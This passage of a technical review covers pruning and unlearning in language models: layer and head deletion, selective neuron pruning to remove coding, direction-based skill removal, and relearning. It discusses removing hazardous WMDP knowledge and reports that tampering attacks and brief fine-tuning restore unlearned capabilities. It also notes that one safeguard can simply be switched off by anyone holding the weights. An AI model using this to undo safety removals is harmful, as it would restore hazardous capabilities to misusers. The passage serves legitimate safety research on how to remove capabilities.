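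Task A requires $w_U = 0$, while task B requires $w_U = a$. Training on both equally gives $w_U = a/2$, $w_V = b$ and $w_W = c$. This leaves an error of $a^2/4$ on each task, and no other weights give a lower average.

The model has three heads, and each weight is the sum of their contributions. For a given feature, a head contributes

$$o\,v\tanh(qk)$$

where $q$, $k$, $v$ and $o$ are four trained numbers that start near zero. Because they multiply one another, a contribution grows very slowly while all four are small and then much faster. By chance, one head takes off first and removes most of the error for that feature before the others have grown. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently small starting values and training steps, each feature ends up almost entirely in one head. Each of the three heads is equally likely to get it, regardless of where the other features end up.

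Take $a = b = c = 2$. After training, the weights are 1, 2 and 2, and the error is 1 on each task. The effect of deleting the head that carries U depends on what else that head carries:

| Other features in U's head | Probability | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/9 | 0 | 4 |
| W | 2/9 | 0 | 8 |
| V | 2/9 | 4 | 4 |
| V and W | 1/9 | 4 | 8 |

The first row is the case in the theorem, where V and W are both outside U's head. Each has a two-thirds chance of being there, so the probability is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In this case, deleting U's head makes task A perfect and quadruples the error on task B. By the theorem, such a trade is available with probability at least 4/9. The second row shows that this bound is conservative. Task A doesn't use W either, so deleting U's head helps A whenever U and V are in different heads, which happens two-thirds of the time.

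In the last two rows the tasks are entangled. A head that task B relies on also carries the feature that task A needs, so deleting it damages both. Which row applies depends only on the random starting values, not on the tasks, much as entanglement in the parity networks varied between training runs.

Deletion is also a limited way to specialise this model. It can set $w_U$ to zero for task A, but only more training can raise $w_U$ from 1 to the 2 that task B requires. Even in the best case for A, the model retains part of task B, because it still responds correctly to W.

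The proof relies on features that the researchers supplied in advance and on heads that cannot mix them. Nguyen and colleagues say it offers one possible mechanism but doesn't show why removing heads helped the language models. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work by Nam and colleagues in which whether a head helps or interferes can depend on context, so real heads may not divide as neatly as those in the proof.

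### Choosing layers by their effect on a task

*TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar search to whole layers. Its method, TALE, removes each layer in turn and measures the model's accuracy on 500 to 1,500 questions from the target task. It permanently deletes the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy, then repeats the search on the shortened model until accuracy falls too far below the original. TALE does not retrain the model, and the residual stream passes directly from the layer before each gap to the layer after it.

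The table shows the most accurate version of Llama-3.1-8B found for each of six benchmarks. Accuracy is in percent, and the number in brackets is how many of the 32 layers were removed. In the last column, the prompt also contained five or eight solved examples.

| Benchmark | No examples in the prompt | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Hard (word problems) | 39.0 → 59.0 (1) | 60.7 → 60.7 (0) |
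| MATH500 (mathematics) | 25.4 → 28.2 (2) | 44.0 → 49.0 (1) |
| BIG-Bench (true-or-false logic) | 77.2 → 85.6 (5) | 70.0 → 83.6 (5) |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.8 → 53.8 (1) | 59.2 → 62.4 (4) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.0 → 90.4 (5) | 90.4 → 92.2 (4) |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.4 → 85.9 (3) | 82.7 → 85.3 (4) |

The largest gain, on GSM8K-Hard, disappears when the prompt contains solved examples. The full model then scores 60.7%, slightly more than the pruned model does without them. Removing layer 3 therefore seems to have made an existing ability easier to use. Pruning probably had a similar effect on Lucie-7B, a model tuned for French conversation, whose MMLU score rose from 13% to 54% when eight layers were removed. The original scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The gains from removing layer 3 on the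 other benchmarks are smaller, but they remain when the prompt contains solved examples.

The best layers to remove depended on the task. Performance on mathematics improved most when early or middle layers were deleted, while tasks that rely more on knowledge did better without some of the later layers. The method of choosing layers also mattered. When Naim and colleagues chose layers by the similarity of their representations instead of by accuracy, removing two lowered Llama's ARC-Easy score from 79.5% to 58.5%.

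Naim and colleagues tried to explain the gains by estimating how much information about the correct answer each layer's output contains. Some layers reduced this estimate, and TALE removed some of them, but removing all of them gave very poor results. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) may partly explain why a model can lose a layer. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and it adjusts the strength of this correction to the previous layer's output. The next layer would therefore have removed some of a deleted layer's contribution anyway.

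### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that deleting layers helps mainly on tasks the model is poorly prepared for. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer to infer a linear function $ax+b$ from examples, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. On functions from this range, TALE could not remove any layer without hurting accuracy. When the range was twice as wide, removing layers cut the average squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. But on the original range, the pruned model's error was nearly 1,500 times that of the full model.

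They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning it on mathematics. The fine-tuned model scored 87.5% on MATH500, and no deletion improved that. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, which differ from the training problems, removing five layers raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%.

The fine-tuning results in *TELL-TALE* fit this account less well. After training on Winogrande, a test of common sense, Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.0%, and removing seven layers then raised its score to 86.7%. That gain of less than two points is small next to the 31 points that training had added. An engineer planning recovery training can therefore expect little extra accuracy from deleting layers, though the smaller model still takes less compute to run.

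Sharma and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. A model's layers are adjusted to the internal representations that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce different representations, and some layers amplify the difference. In the mathematics model, the representations of different tokens were farther apart for MMLU questions than for MATH500 problems. Removing the five layers brought the MMLU distances closer to those for MATH500.

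To test whether the distortion causes the errors, they kept layer 24 but inserted a linear map after it that approximately undoes its effect. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, close to the 37.8% they got by removing the layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because undoing a layer's whole effect is nearly the same as removing the layer, so accuracy should rise whatever made the layer harmful. Repeating the procedure for all five layers recovered 3.1 points of the 7.4-point gain.

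Pruning for one task had mixed effects on others. Deleting the layers that lowered accuracy on the MMLU questions made the model worse at MATH500. But a model pruned for high-school mathematics improved slightly on high-school computer science, from 66% to 68%. Neither paper retrained a model on a skill that pruning had weakened, so neither shows whether any skill was completely lost. Much of what the original model learned could still be there, since removing five of Llama-3.1-8B's layers leaves about 86% of its weights.

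## Removing coding ability from language models while keeping the rest

An engineer who worries about one dangerous skill may want to remove it from a general model rather than make a narrow one. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried removing programming, a powerful skill that has good data sets and poses little risk to study. They measured both coding and other abilities as they pruned, so their results show how much general ability a model loses with each further loss of coding ability.

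### Scoring neurons by a ratio

Their method, selective pruning, compares a neuron's activity on a forget set, which represents the unwanted skill, with its activity on a retain set, which represents everything else. Most neurons output roughly zero on most inputs, so a neuron that departs from zero on some kind of text is probably passing on information about it. Pochinkov and Schoots tried four measures of this departure:

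- Frequency is the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero.
- Mean absolute activation averages the size of the activation and ignores its sign.
- Root mean square averages the squared activations and takes the square root, so rare but strong activations count for more.
- Standard deviation measures how much the activation varies.

A neuron that outputs 4 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the others has a frequency of 0.01, a mean absolute activation of 0.04, and a root mean square and standard deviation of about 0.4. A neuron that outputs 0.4 on every token has the same root mean square, but its standard deviation is zero because its output doesn't depend on the text.

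For any of these measures $I$, the score of neuron $n$ is

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ again prevents division by zero. Pruning removes the neurons with the highest scores. The mean absolute activation gave the most reliable results, and the main experiments use it.

Scoring neurons by the ratio of distractor activity to target activity protects shared neurons better than scoring them by the difference, as Siam and colleagues did. In their example, neurons A and B got the same score. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for B, so pruning removes B first and spares A, which is more active on the target.

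But pruning by a ratio can still remove a neuron that is very active on general text. A neuron with an activity of 6 on code and 3 on general text scores 2, while one with 0.3 and 0.2 scores 1.5. Pruning removes the first one sooner, even though it is fifteen times as active on general text.

### The cost of losing code

The forget set was code from GitHub in many programming languages. The retain set was the Pile, a broad collection of text, without the documents labelled as GitHub. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at each of 50 steps, until none were left. After each step they rescored the remaining neurons, in case backup components had taken over from the removed ones.

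Pruning OPT-6.7B, a Meta language model, until its accuracy at predicting code tokens fell by 80% also lowered its accuracy on general text by about 20%. Milder pruning that lowered code accuracy by about 35% lowered general accuracy by only 5%. When perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on general text had doubled. Because perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, these changes correspond to loss increases of 4.2 nats per token on code and 0.7 on general text.

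The pruning therefore reduced coding ability more than general ability, but it clearly damaged both. Before pruning, the smaller OPT-1.3B predicts 70.5% of code tokens and 51.3% of general tokens correctly. If the larger model starts from similar figures, it ends up with about 14% and 41%, which makes it very unlikely to write a working program. Recovery training on general text might repair some of the damage to its general ability, though the study didn't include any.

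Removing a narrower behaviour did less damage to the model's other abilities. Pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5.

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried the reverse, removing general text and keeping code, which is close to the narrowing task of the earlier cases. Accuracy again fell faster on the set to be forgotten, now general text, than on the one to be kept. But mean absolute activation was no longer the best measure for choosing which feed-forward neurons to prune, and some ways of pruning attention did worse than random pruning, so a measure that works for removing a skill may not be the best one for isolating it.

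### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and heads

An attention head holds the information it has gathered as a short list of numbers before writing to the residual stream. Pochinkov and Schoots treated each number as an attention neuron, which let them prune parts of a head. They compared components by the largest gap during pruning between the drop in code accuracy and the drop in general accuracy. For example, an 80% drop on code and a 20% drop on general text give a gap of 60 percentage points.

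| Model | Gap when pruning feed-forward neurons | Gap when pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward neurons separated code from general text much better in three of the four models. In the fourth, Pythia, the two kinds of neuron were about equal.

Removing whole attention heads worked less well than removing attention neurons or feed-forward neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots compared the three using a more lenient measure, which ignores the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten. Removing heads from Pythia-1.4B gave a gap of 18.9, against 37.4 for attention neurons and 38.7 for feed-forward neurons. In OPT-1.3B, the figures were 15.1, 37.6 and 65.6. This agrees with Li and Subramani's finding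 that finer components separate skills better. Each head was scored by the mean or median over its neurons and kept or removed as a whole, even if it had a few code neurons among many general ones.

### The dropout hypothesis

Pythia was also the least separable family overall, and the only one trained without dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of a network's activations at each training step. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to remove, because it discourages a network from relying on any one neuron and so should make skills more redundant. They now suggest that it makes neurons more specialised, and cite an experiment by Pona in which dropout suppressed superposition.

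The comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in other ways. OPT uses a different activation function from Pythia, though that can't be the whole explanation, since Galactica and RoBERTa use the same function as Pythia and their skills still separated better. The training data also differed, and Pythia was trained on the Pile, the source of the retain set. Because Pythia was the only family trained without dropout, anything else peculiar to it could account for the result.

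Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) found contrary evidence in a controlled experiment. For *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, they trained models that differed only in whether they used dropout, then tried to change facts stored in the BERT versions. One editing method, MEND, succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout, while another, ReFT, worked equally well in both. Liu and colleagues suspect that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which is the redundancy Pochinkov and Schoots had expected.

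The two results may be compatible, because selective pruning scores neurons by their activity. Ablation scores miss duplicate neurons, but duplicates that are active on code all have a high ratio, so selective pruning removes them together. Dropout could therefore create spare copies of a skill and still make the skill easier to prune by this method.

Liu and colleagues also trained matched Pythia models with and without dropout and released them, so a researcher could test the hypothesis by pruning coding ability from both models in each pair. Even if dropout helps, their models performed better without it. They also note that developers of large language models no longer use dropout, so current models may resemble Pythia more than OPT in this respect.

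### Python and other programming languages

Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to remove Python while keeping other code than to remove code while keeping general text. This is probably because predicting different programming languages takes many of the same skills, such as matching brackets, tracking variables and following loops. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* supports this explanation with evidence that some neurons specialise in a single programming language, while code generation in general depends on other, universal neurons.

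The data may have made the separation look worse than it was. The retain set was GitHub code in all languages. The paper describes removing code from the Pile, but it doesn't describe removing Python from the retain set. If Python files remained, Python neurons would also count as important for the retain set, and any loss of Python ability would automatically lower performance on that set.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines eleven programming languages and English separately in two Llama models. The researchers recorded how often each neuron was active on each language and looked for neurons active mainly on one or two. They then removed about 400 neurons per language and measured the change in perplexity on every language. Removing the English neurons barely affected the programming languages. For C# and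 Java, however, the researchers struggled to find neurons they could remove without also harming other programming languages.

They also measured how similarly the models represent equivalent programs. The alignment score for two languages is the share of programs whose internal representation is closer to that of their own translation than to that of any other program. C# aligned best with the other languages overall, while Python aligned less well than most. Python should therefore be one of the easier languages to remove, and a similar experiment on C# or Java might show even more entanglement.

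Python's closest match was JavaScript. This fits the earlier finding that Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models Kargaran and colleagues studied, lost most of its JavaScript performance when its Python-specific neurons were removed.

### Shifting activations instead of deleting neurons

A neuron that serves two skills may behave differently for each, which suggests changing its value only when the unwanted skill is in use. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, built a method called Neuron Adjust on this idea. For each neuron, it estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neuron's input sum on the forget set ($f$) and the retain set ($r$), assuming a normal distribution in both cases. If a new value $v$ is more likely under the forget distribution, the method usually replaces it with

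$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

Suppose a neuron averages 2 on code with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on mathematics with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the code average. Neuron Adjust changes it to −0.5, one standard deviation below the mathematics average. The new value is within the normal range for mathematics but on the opposite side of the average, so less of the code signal survives. Neuron Adjust leaves values typical of mathematics unchanged.

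Adjusting up to 3% of the neurons in four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters weakened the chosen skill and had little effect on MMLU scores, though the skill meant to be kept also declined slightly. Because human languages share neurons, making Llama-3-8B lose German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic in this way also substantially damaged its ability in at least one of the other languages tested.

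Li and colleagues used selective pruning as a baseline. It removed mathematics and kept coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their neurons. They attribute this to neurons that the two skills share.

In the smaller models, 0.01% is only a few dozen neurons, and losing neurons that only mathematics and code depend on would not turn all output into nonsense. A more likely cause is the loss of a few very active neurons that the model needs for any text, which selecting neurons by a ratio can fail to prevent. Pochinkov and Schoots saw a similar failure in Llama-2-7B. After two pruning steps that each removed 0.5% of the neurons, the model's MMLU score fell to 0% and its perplexity rose above 100,000. They suspect that the pruning had deleted strongly activated neurons that affect how the network rescales its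 signals. The nonsense output is therefore weak evidence about how entangled mathematics and code are.

Li and colleagues' second method, Key Space Detection, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It records the range of activations that the unwanted skill produces in each neuron of a layer. If a new query falls inside that range for every neuron, the model replies that the query is not valid. For most skills, this lowered performance on the unwanted skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. But recognising a programming question is much easier than separating the circuits that answer it. The weights still hold the whole skill, so anyone who has them can switch off the check.

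### Removing directions

When coding and other skills share neurons, another option is to remove a direction, a particular combination of activations, rather than whole neurons. Suppose code changes the activations of two neurons by (1, 1) and general text changes them by (1, −1). Both skills use both neurons, so deleting either neuron harms both skills. But the two directions are perpendicular, so removing the component along (1, 1) eliminates the code signal and leaves the general one intact.

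This doesn't help when the directions overlap. If general text uses (1, 0) instead, removing the code direction (1, 1) reduces the general-text signal to (0.5, −0.5), half its original squared size. An engineer can fully protect general text by removing only (0, 1), the part of the code direction perpendicular to (1, 0), but this leaves the code signal at (1, 0), also half its original squared size.

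In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) used training to search for suitable directions. They gave each weight matrix in Llama-3.2-1B a rank-2 LoRA correction, made of two thin matrices that are each two numbers wide. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the correction has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. Training reduced the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one on the chosen skill, while a penalty kept the correction nearly inactive on general text.

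They did this separately for 24 skills, none of which was coding. The table shows seven of them. Before the edits, perplexity was 11.12 and average accuracy on a mixed set of tasks was 49.7%.

| Skill removed | Accuracy on that skill (%) | Perplexity afterwards | Mixed tasks afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 → 0 | 11.11 | 51.6 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4 → 19.4 | 11.21 | 48.0 |
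| Logical reasoning | 93.9 → 51.5 | 11.29 | 46.0 |
| Common sense | 94.9 → 56.4 | 12.42 | 37.9 |
| Dialogue | 82.5 → 0 | 13.56 | 41.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 → 24.1 | 17.18 | 42.6 |
| Language generation | 100 → 77.8 | 50.60 | 41.5 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that skills involving a lot of text generation are hardest to isolate because they rely on broadly shared circuits. The perplexity figure exaggerates the difficulty for language generation, since perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is much of what generating it requires. But accuracy on the mixed tasks also fell, and it fell furthest after the removal of common sense, which hardly affected perplexity.

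The 0% accuracy on mathematics may not mean that the ability was completely removed. Fu and colleagues define accuracy as how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would score about 50%. A score of 0% suggests that the model can still distinguish them but now gives the wrong one a higher probability. Their training formula would allow this, since it keeps rewarding the model after the wrong answer has become more probable than the right one.

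To measure how much two skills overlap, Fu and colleagues computed the correlation between the LoRA weights trained for each. Related skills, such as different kinds of reasoning, tended to cluster together. A high correlation means that similar edits removed both skills, which is indirect evidence that the skills share mechanisms. But a low correlation doesn't show that two skills are separate. Reversing the sign of every number in both of one skill's LoRA matrices leaves their product, and so the edit, unchanged, but turns a correlation of 1 into −1.

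### The overlap between a skill and everything else

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured overlap in the model's activations. Their method, LOCUS, removes hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapped activations between the two to find the parts of the network that mattered most. In those parts, they took the main directions in which the paired activations differed. These directions define the capability subspace, and harmless text supplies a utility subspace in the same way. The overlap is

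$$\Omega = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where $r$ is the number of capability directions and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces. A value of 0 means that they are perpendicular, and 1 means that the capability subspace lies entirely within the utility subspace.

Across three models and three subjects, the overlap was about 0.19 to 0.32. A value of 0.25 could mean that every capability direction is at 60 degrees to the utility subspace, or that a quarter of the directions are fully shared and the rest are not shared at all. Cutting out the unshared directions would remove a different amount of the skill in each case, so the average alone isn't enough to determine how separable a skill is.

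An overlap of 0.19 is far above chance, since two random subspaces of the sizes used for Qwen3-8B would have an overlap below 0.02. The true entanglement may be greater than measured, because subtracting a harmless question from a similar hazardous one cancels whatever both require, such as reading English and knowing basic biology. The hazardous subjects overlapped much less with one another, at about 0.08 to 0.10.

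LOCUS removes only the part of the capability subspace that is perpendicular to the utility subspace, like the direction (0, 1) in the example. It then trains a small share of the weights to weaken the skill further, avoiding changes that would affect performance on harmless text. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% (guessing gives 25%) and MMLU accuracy from 67.4% to 64.9%. Ordinary training against the hazardous answers reached a similar WMDP score but reduced MMLU accuracy to 56.8%. Removing biology changed the chemistry and cybersecurity scores by at most one point.

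These results make it plausible that directions separate skills better than neurons do, but no study here compares the two on the same skill and model. LOCUS removed specialist knowledge, which is probably easier to separate from general text than programming is. It also selected where to edit and retrained some weights, so its results can't be attributed entirely to editing directions instead of neurons. Protecting the utility directions added little by itself, raising retained performance from 94.8% to 95.7% of the original at a WMDP accuracy of about 43%.

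A change of basis isn't enough either. Pochinkov and Schoots rewrote the attention weights of two models so that the neurons corresponded to directions perpendicular to one another. This left the models' output practically unchanged but made pruning no more selective. They chose the directions by how strongly the weights transmit them, not by which task uses them. LOCUS and SCALPEL both used examples of the unwanted skill to choose directions, which may matter more than the change of basis itself.

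### Removed or only disrupted

Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning is more likely than other methods to erase a skill instead of hiding it. They didn't retrain the pruned models on code to test this, because of the cost. Fu and colleagues report no relearning test for their edits either.

Das and Roy tested whether Qwen3-8B could relearn what LOCUS had removed by fine-tuning the edited model on 100 biology questions. Its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 44.5% after 25 steps and 58.4% after 100 steps, close to the original 64.8%. When ordinary training against the hazardous answers was used instead of LOCUS, the model recovered to 61.0% by step 25. LOCUS therefore slowed relearning but did not prevent it. If the test questions were not among the 100 training questions, much of the knowledge must still have been in the model's weights, because so little training could hardly have taught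 it the answers.

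## Place names removed from small language models and relearned

Das and Roy tested relearning after an edit that also retrained some of the weights. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), tested it after pruning alone. This early work used three small models. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and DistilGPT2 has 82 million. The paper lists GPT-2 at 1.5 billion, but the results cover only 12 layers, which matches the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million.

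Lo and colleagues fine-tuned each model for named-entity recognition, which means marking the names in a text and sorting them into people, places, organisations and others. The training ran for three epochs, or passes through about 15,000 labelled sentences. They then tried to remove the concept of location from the models.

### Ranking and pruning the neurons

To find the neurons for location, they used a separate collection of text with a label for the meaning of each token. They ranked every neuron $n$ by the difference between its mean activation on location tokens and on all others:

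$$r_n = \left|\,\mu_{\text{location},n}-\mu_{\text{other},n}\,\right|$$

A neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words scores 0.7, and so does one that averages 0.1 on place names and 0.8 on other words. Like the selectivity score of Siam and colleagues, this score measures a neuron's activity, not its effect on the loss.

The "neurons" seem to be the values that each layer passes on through the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons. For example, neuron 4148 of DistilBERT is in layer 5, which is consistent with 768 neurons per layer, the width of its residual stream. Lo and colleagues zeroed the weights of the top-ranked half of these neurons and retrained the models on named-entity recognition.

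They measured performance by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the real names that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives average F1 over three runs, for all kinds of name together:

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons removed | DistilGPT2, location neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
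|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability to recognize place names and regained most of it within two epochs. In a single run, its F1 on place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then rose to 0.941.

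Pruning for location also removed most of the model's ability to label people and organisations. F1 fell by about 95% on place names and by 96% on all names together.

### Random pruning did more damage in DistilGPT2

In DistilGPT2, removing the location neurons lowered F1 by only 0.049, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.224. This weakens the claim that the ranking had found the neurons the model relied on. Lo and colleagues say they expected the larger loss from removing random neurons because those neurons probably don't capture concepts critical to the task, but by that reasoning the loss should have been smaller.

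A possible explanation is damage to layer 0, the first layer, which holds the initial representation of each token and on which every later layer depends. Random pruning removes about half of its neurons. Pruning by rank left the layer almost intact in DistilGPT2, where it held at most 1% of the top-ranked location neurons. In DistilBERT, which collapsed, layer 0 held 12% of the top-ranked neurons, so pruning removed roughly 330 of the layer's 768 neurons. The collapse may therefore be due more to damage to the first layer than to lost location knowledge. Random pruning of DistilBERT would test this, but Lo and colleagues report that baseline only for DistilGPT2.

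### Where the concept reappeared

After retraining, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again and converted each rank into a saliency score. The top 100 neurons get a score of 1, and each further group of 100 gets a slightly lower one. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of the neurons that scored above 0.5, more than any other layer. After retraining, it held 9%, and layer 4's share had risen from 14% to 20%. They conclude that the concept had moved to earlier layers.

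Part of this shift follows from the pruning itself. The researchers removed the top half of neurons by saliency, those scoring above 0.5. By these figures, the last layer lost about 590 of its 768 neurons. Because saliency depends only on rank, neurons elsewhere moved into the vacant top places, and would have even if their activations had stayed the same. Comparing the activation differences before and after retraining, rather than their ranks, would show more clearly whether earlier layers had learned anything about location.

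The results for DistilGPT2 may even show the opposite. In the location experiment, the last layer's share reportedly fell from 26% to 8%. But in the random-pruning experiment, the last layer's share was only 7% in the unpruned model, whose figures for every layer are within one percentage point of the location experiment's "after" column. Lo and colleagues probably swapped the location experiment's "before" and "after" columns, which would mean the last layer's share rose, as it did in GPT-2, from 1% to 11%.

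They also checked whether the concept had moved to neurons that already responded to something similar. For each neuron, they took the five tokens that best accounted for its activity before pruning and the five that best accounted for it after retraining. They converted the tokens to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together for words with related meanings, and averaged each set. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two averages, and they counted a score above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

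In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency for location after retraining also tended to have high similarity, which suggests that they had responded to related words all along. Neuron 4148 originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top tokens included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Bronze" again, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". The neuron had become more polysemantic, combining its old role with the new one.

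The pattern is weaker in general than in this example. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above 0.5 on similarity whether or not they were salient for location. When the researchers repeated the DistilBERT experiment with names of people, the last two layers had the highest average saliency after retraining (0.80 and 0.87) but average similarities of 0.11 and 0.04. Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship between the two measures is unclear.

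### Recovery or fresh learning

Retraining used labelled examples of the task that pruning had damaged, with about 14,000 labelled place names across two epochs and roughly 3,700 training steps. Three epochs had been enough to teach the task originally, so even a model that retained none of it might have recovered most of its performance in two. DistilGPT2 ended up well above its original score, so it must have learned something new during retraining.

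Separating recovery from fresh learning requires a control model that never had the skill but gets the same retraining. Here, that could be DistilBERT before any training on named entities, with the same neurons removed. If it reached an F1 of 0.90 after two epochs, only 0.015 of the pruned model's 0.915 could be due to what survived pruning. The 1,000-step recovery in the parity networks lacks a similar control.

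Even this control would test only the labelling skill. DistilBERT had already learned from general text that "Paris" and "London" appear in similar contexts, and the control would have learned that too. Testing whether pruning removed the concept of location would require a model whose original training text contained no place names.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, so they could compare unlearned classifiers with a control that had never seen the forgotten pictures. They used several unlearning methods to make a classifier forget unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which lowered its accuracy on them to about 50%. Further training on only the remaining pictures raised that accuracy to nearly 100% for many methods. The control stayed at 50% after the same training, so the classifiers that recovered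 must have kept information about the forgotten pictures. The test showed little for typical pictures, because unlearned classifiers behaved much like the control.

The control can also be used to measure how much time the remnants save. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise whether an input satisfies any of several logical clauses, then made them forget one clause. After gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples, the networks needed a median of 7 epochs to detect the clause 80% of the time again. The control networks, which were new and had learned only the other clauses by imitating the original, needed 17, so the remnants seem to have saved about 10 epochs.

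Kodama and colleagues also found that when they retrained the networks on other clauses, almost all of the change in the weights was directly back towards their original values. A pruned network can't recover this way if its deleted neurons stay deleted. It has to rebuild the skill in the surviving neurons, so relearning may take longer after pruning than after unlearning.

### Relearning in larger models

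Most recent measurements of relearning in larger language models come from unlearning research, and they show very fast recovery. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reversed the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples, and sometimes in a single step. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) recovered nearly all of the removed performance on the biology part of WMDP after 200 steps of eight examples each. Both used far less retraining than Lo and colleagues did.

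Models take much longer to learn material they never learned before than to relearn material that was removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to exclude hazardous biology. These models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid one of the added safeguards. So if a model regains an ability within a few hundred steps, the ability was probably still in its weights.

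Other experiments have also found that models can relearn removed knowledge. Deeb and Roger retrained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 628 of the facts removed from it and recovered at least 88% of its accuracy on other removed facts. To check that learning some facts of this kind doesn't help a model guess the rest, they ran the same retraining on a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the birthdays held out for testing. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), Llama 2 models rapidly relearned removed material after three common unlearning methods. A new method slowed the relearning but still fell short of a model retrained without the material.

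These figures may exaggerate how quickly a pruned skill would return. Unlearning, unlike pruning, can train neurons to suppress knowledge while leaving it intact, as *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes. Retraining then only has to undo the suppression.

Heavier damage to the weights seems to slow relearning. Lee and colleagues took models that had unlearned a skill, shrank all of their weights and added random noise, then repaired them by distillation from the undamaged versions. The more they damaged a model, the more slowly it relearned the skill. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and took 60–80% as much compute to produce. Pruning followed by recovery training also damages and repairs a network, but the pruning step leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so its effect on relearning could be smaller.

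*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) is a closer parallel to pruning because it edits the parameters that encode a chosen concept. This left a Gemma model with 14.3% of its original accuracy on the concept. Retraining on related text that didn't contain the answers to the test questions raised this to 51.5%, compared with 85.4% for the next most effective method. In a Llama model, it reached 65.4%. Direct editing therefore left less to recover than ordinary unlearning did, though how much of the rise came from remnants of the concept depends on what the same text would teach a model that had never learned it.

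## GPT-OSS-20B cut down to translation

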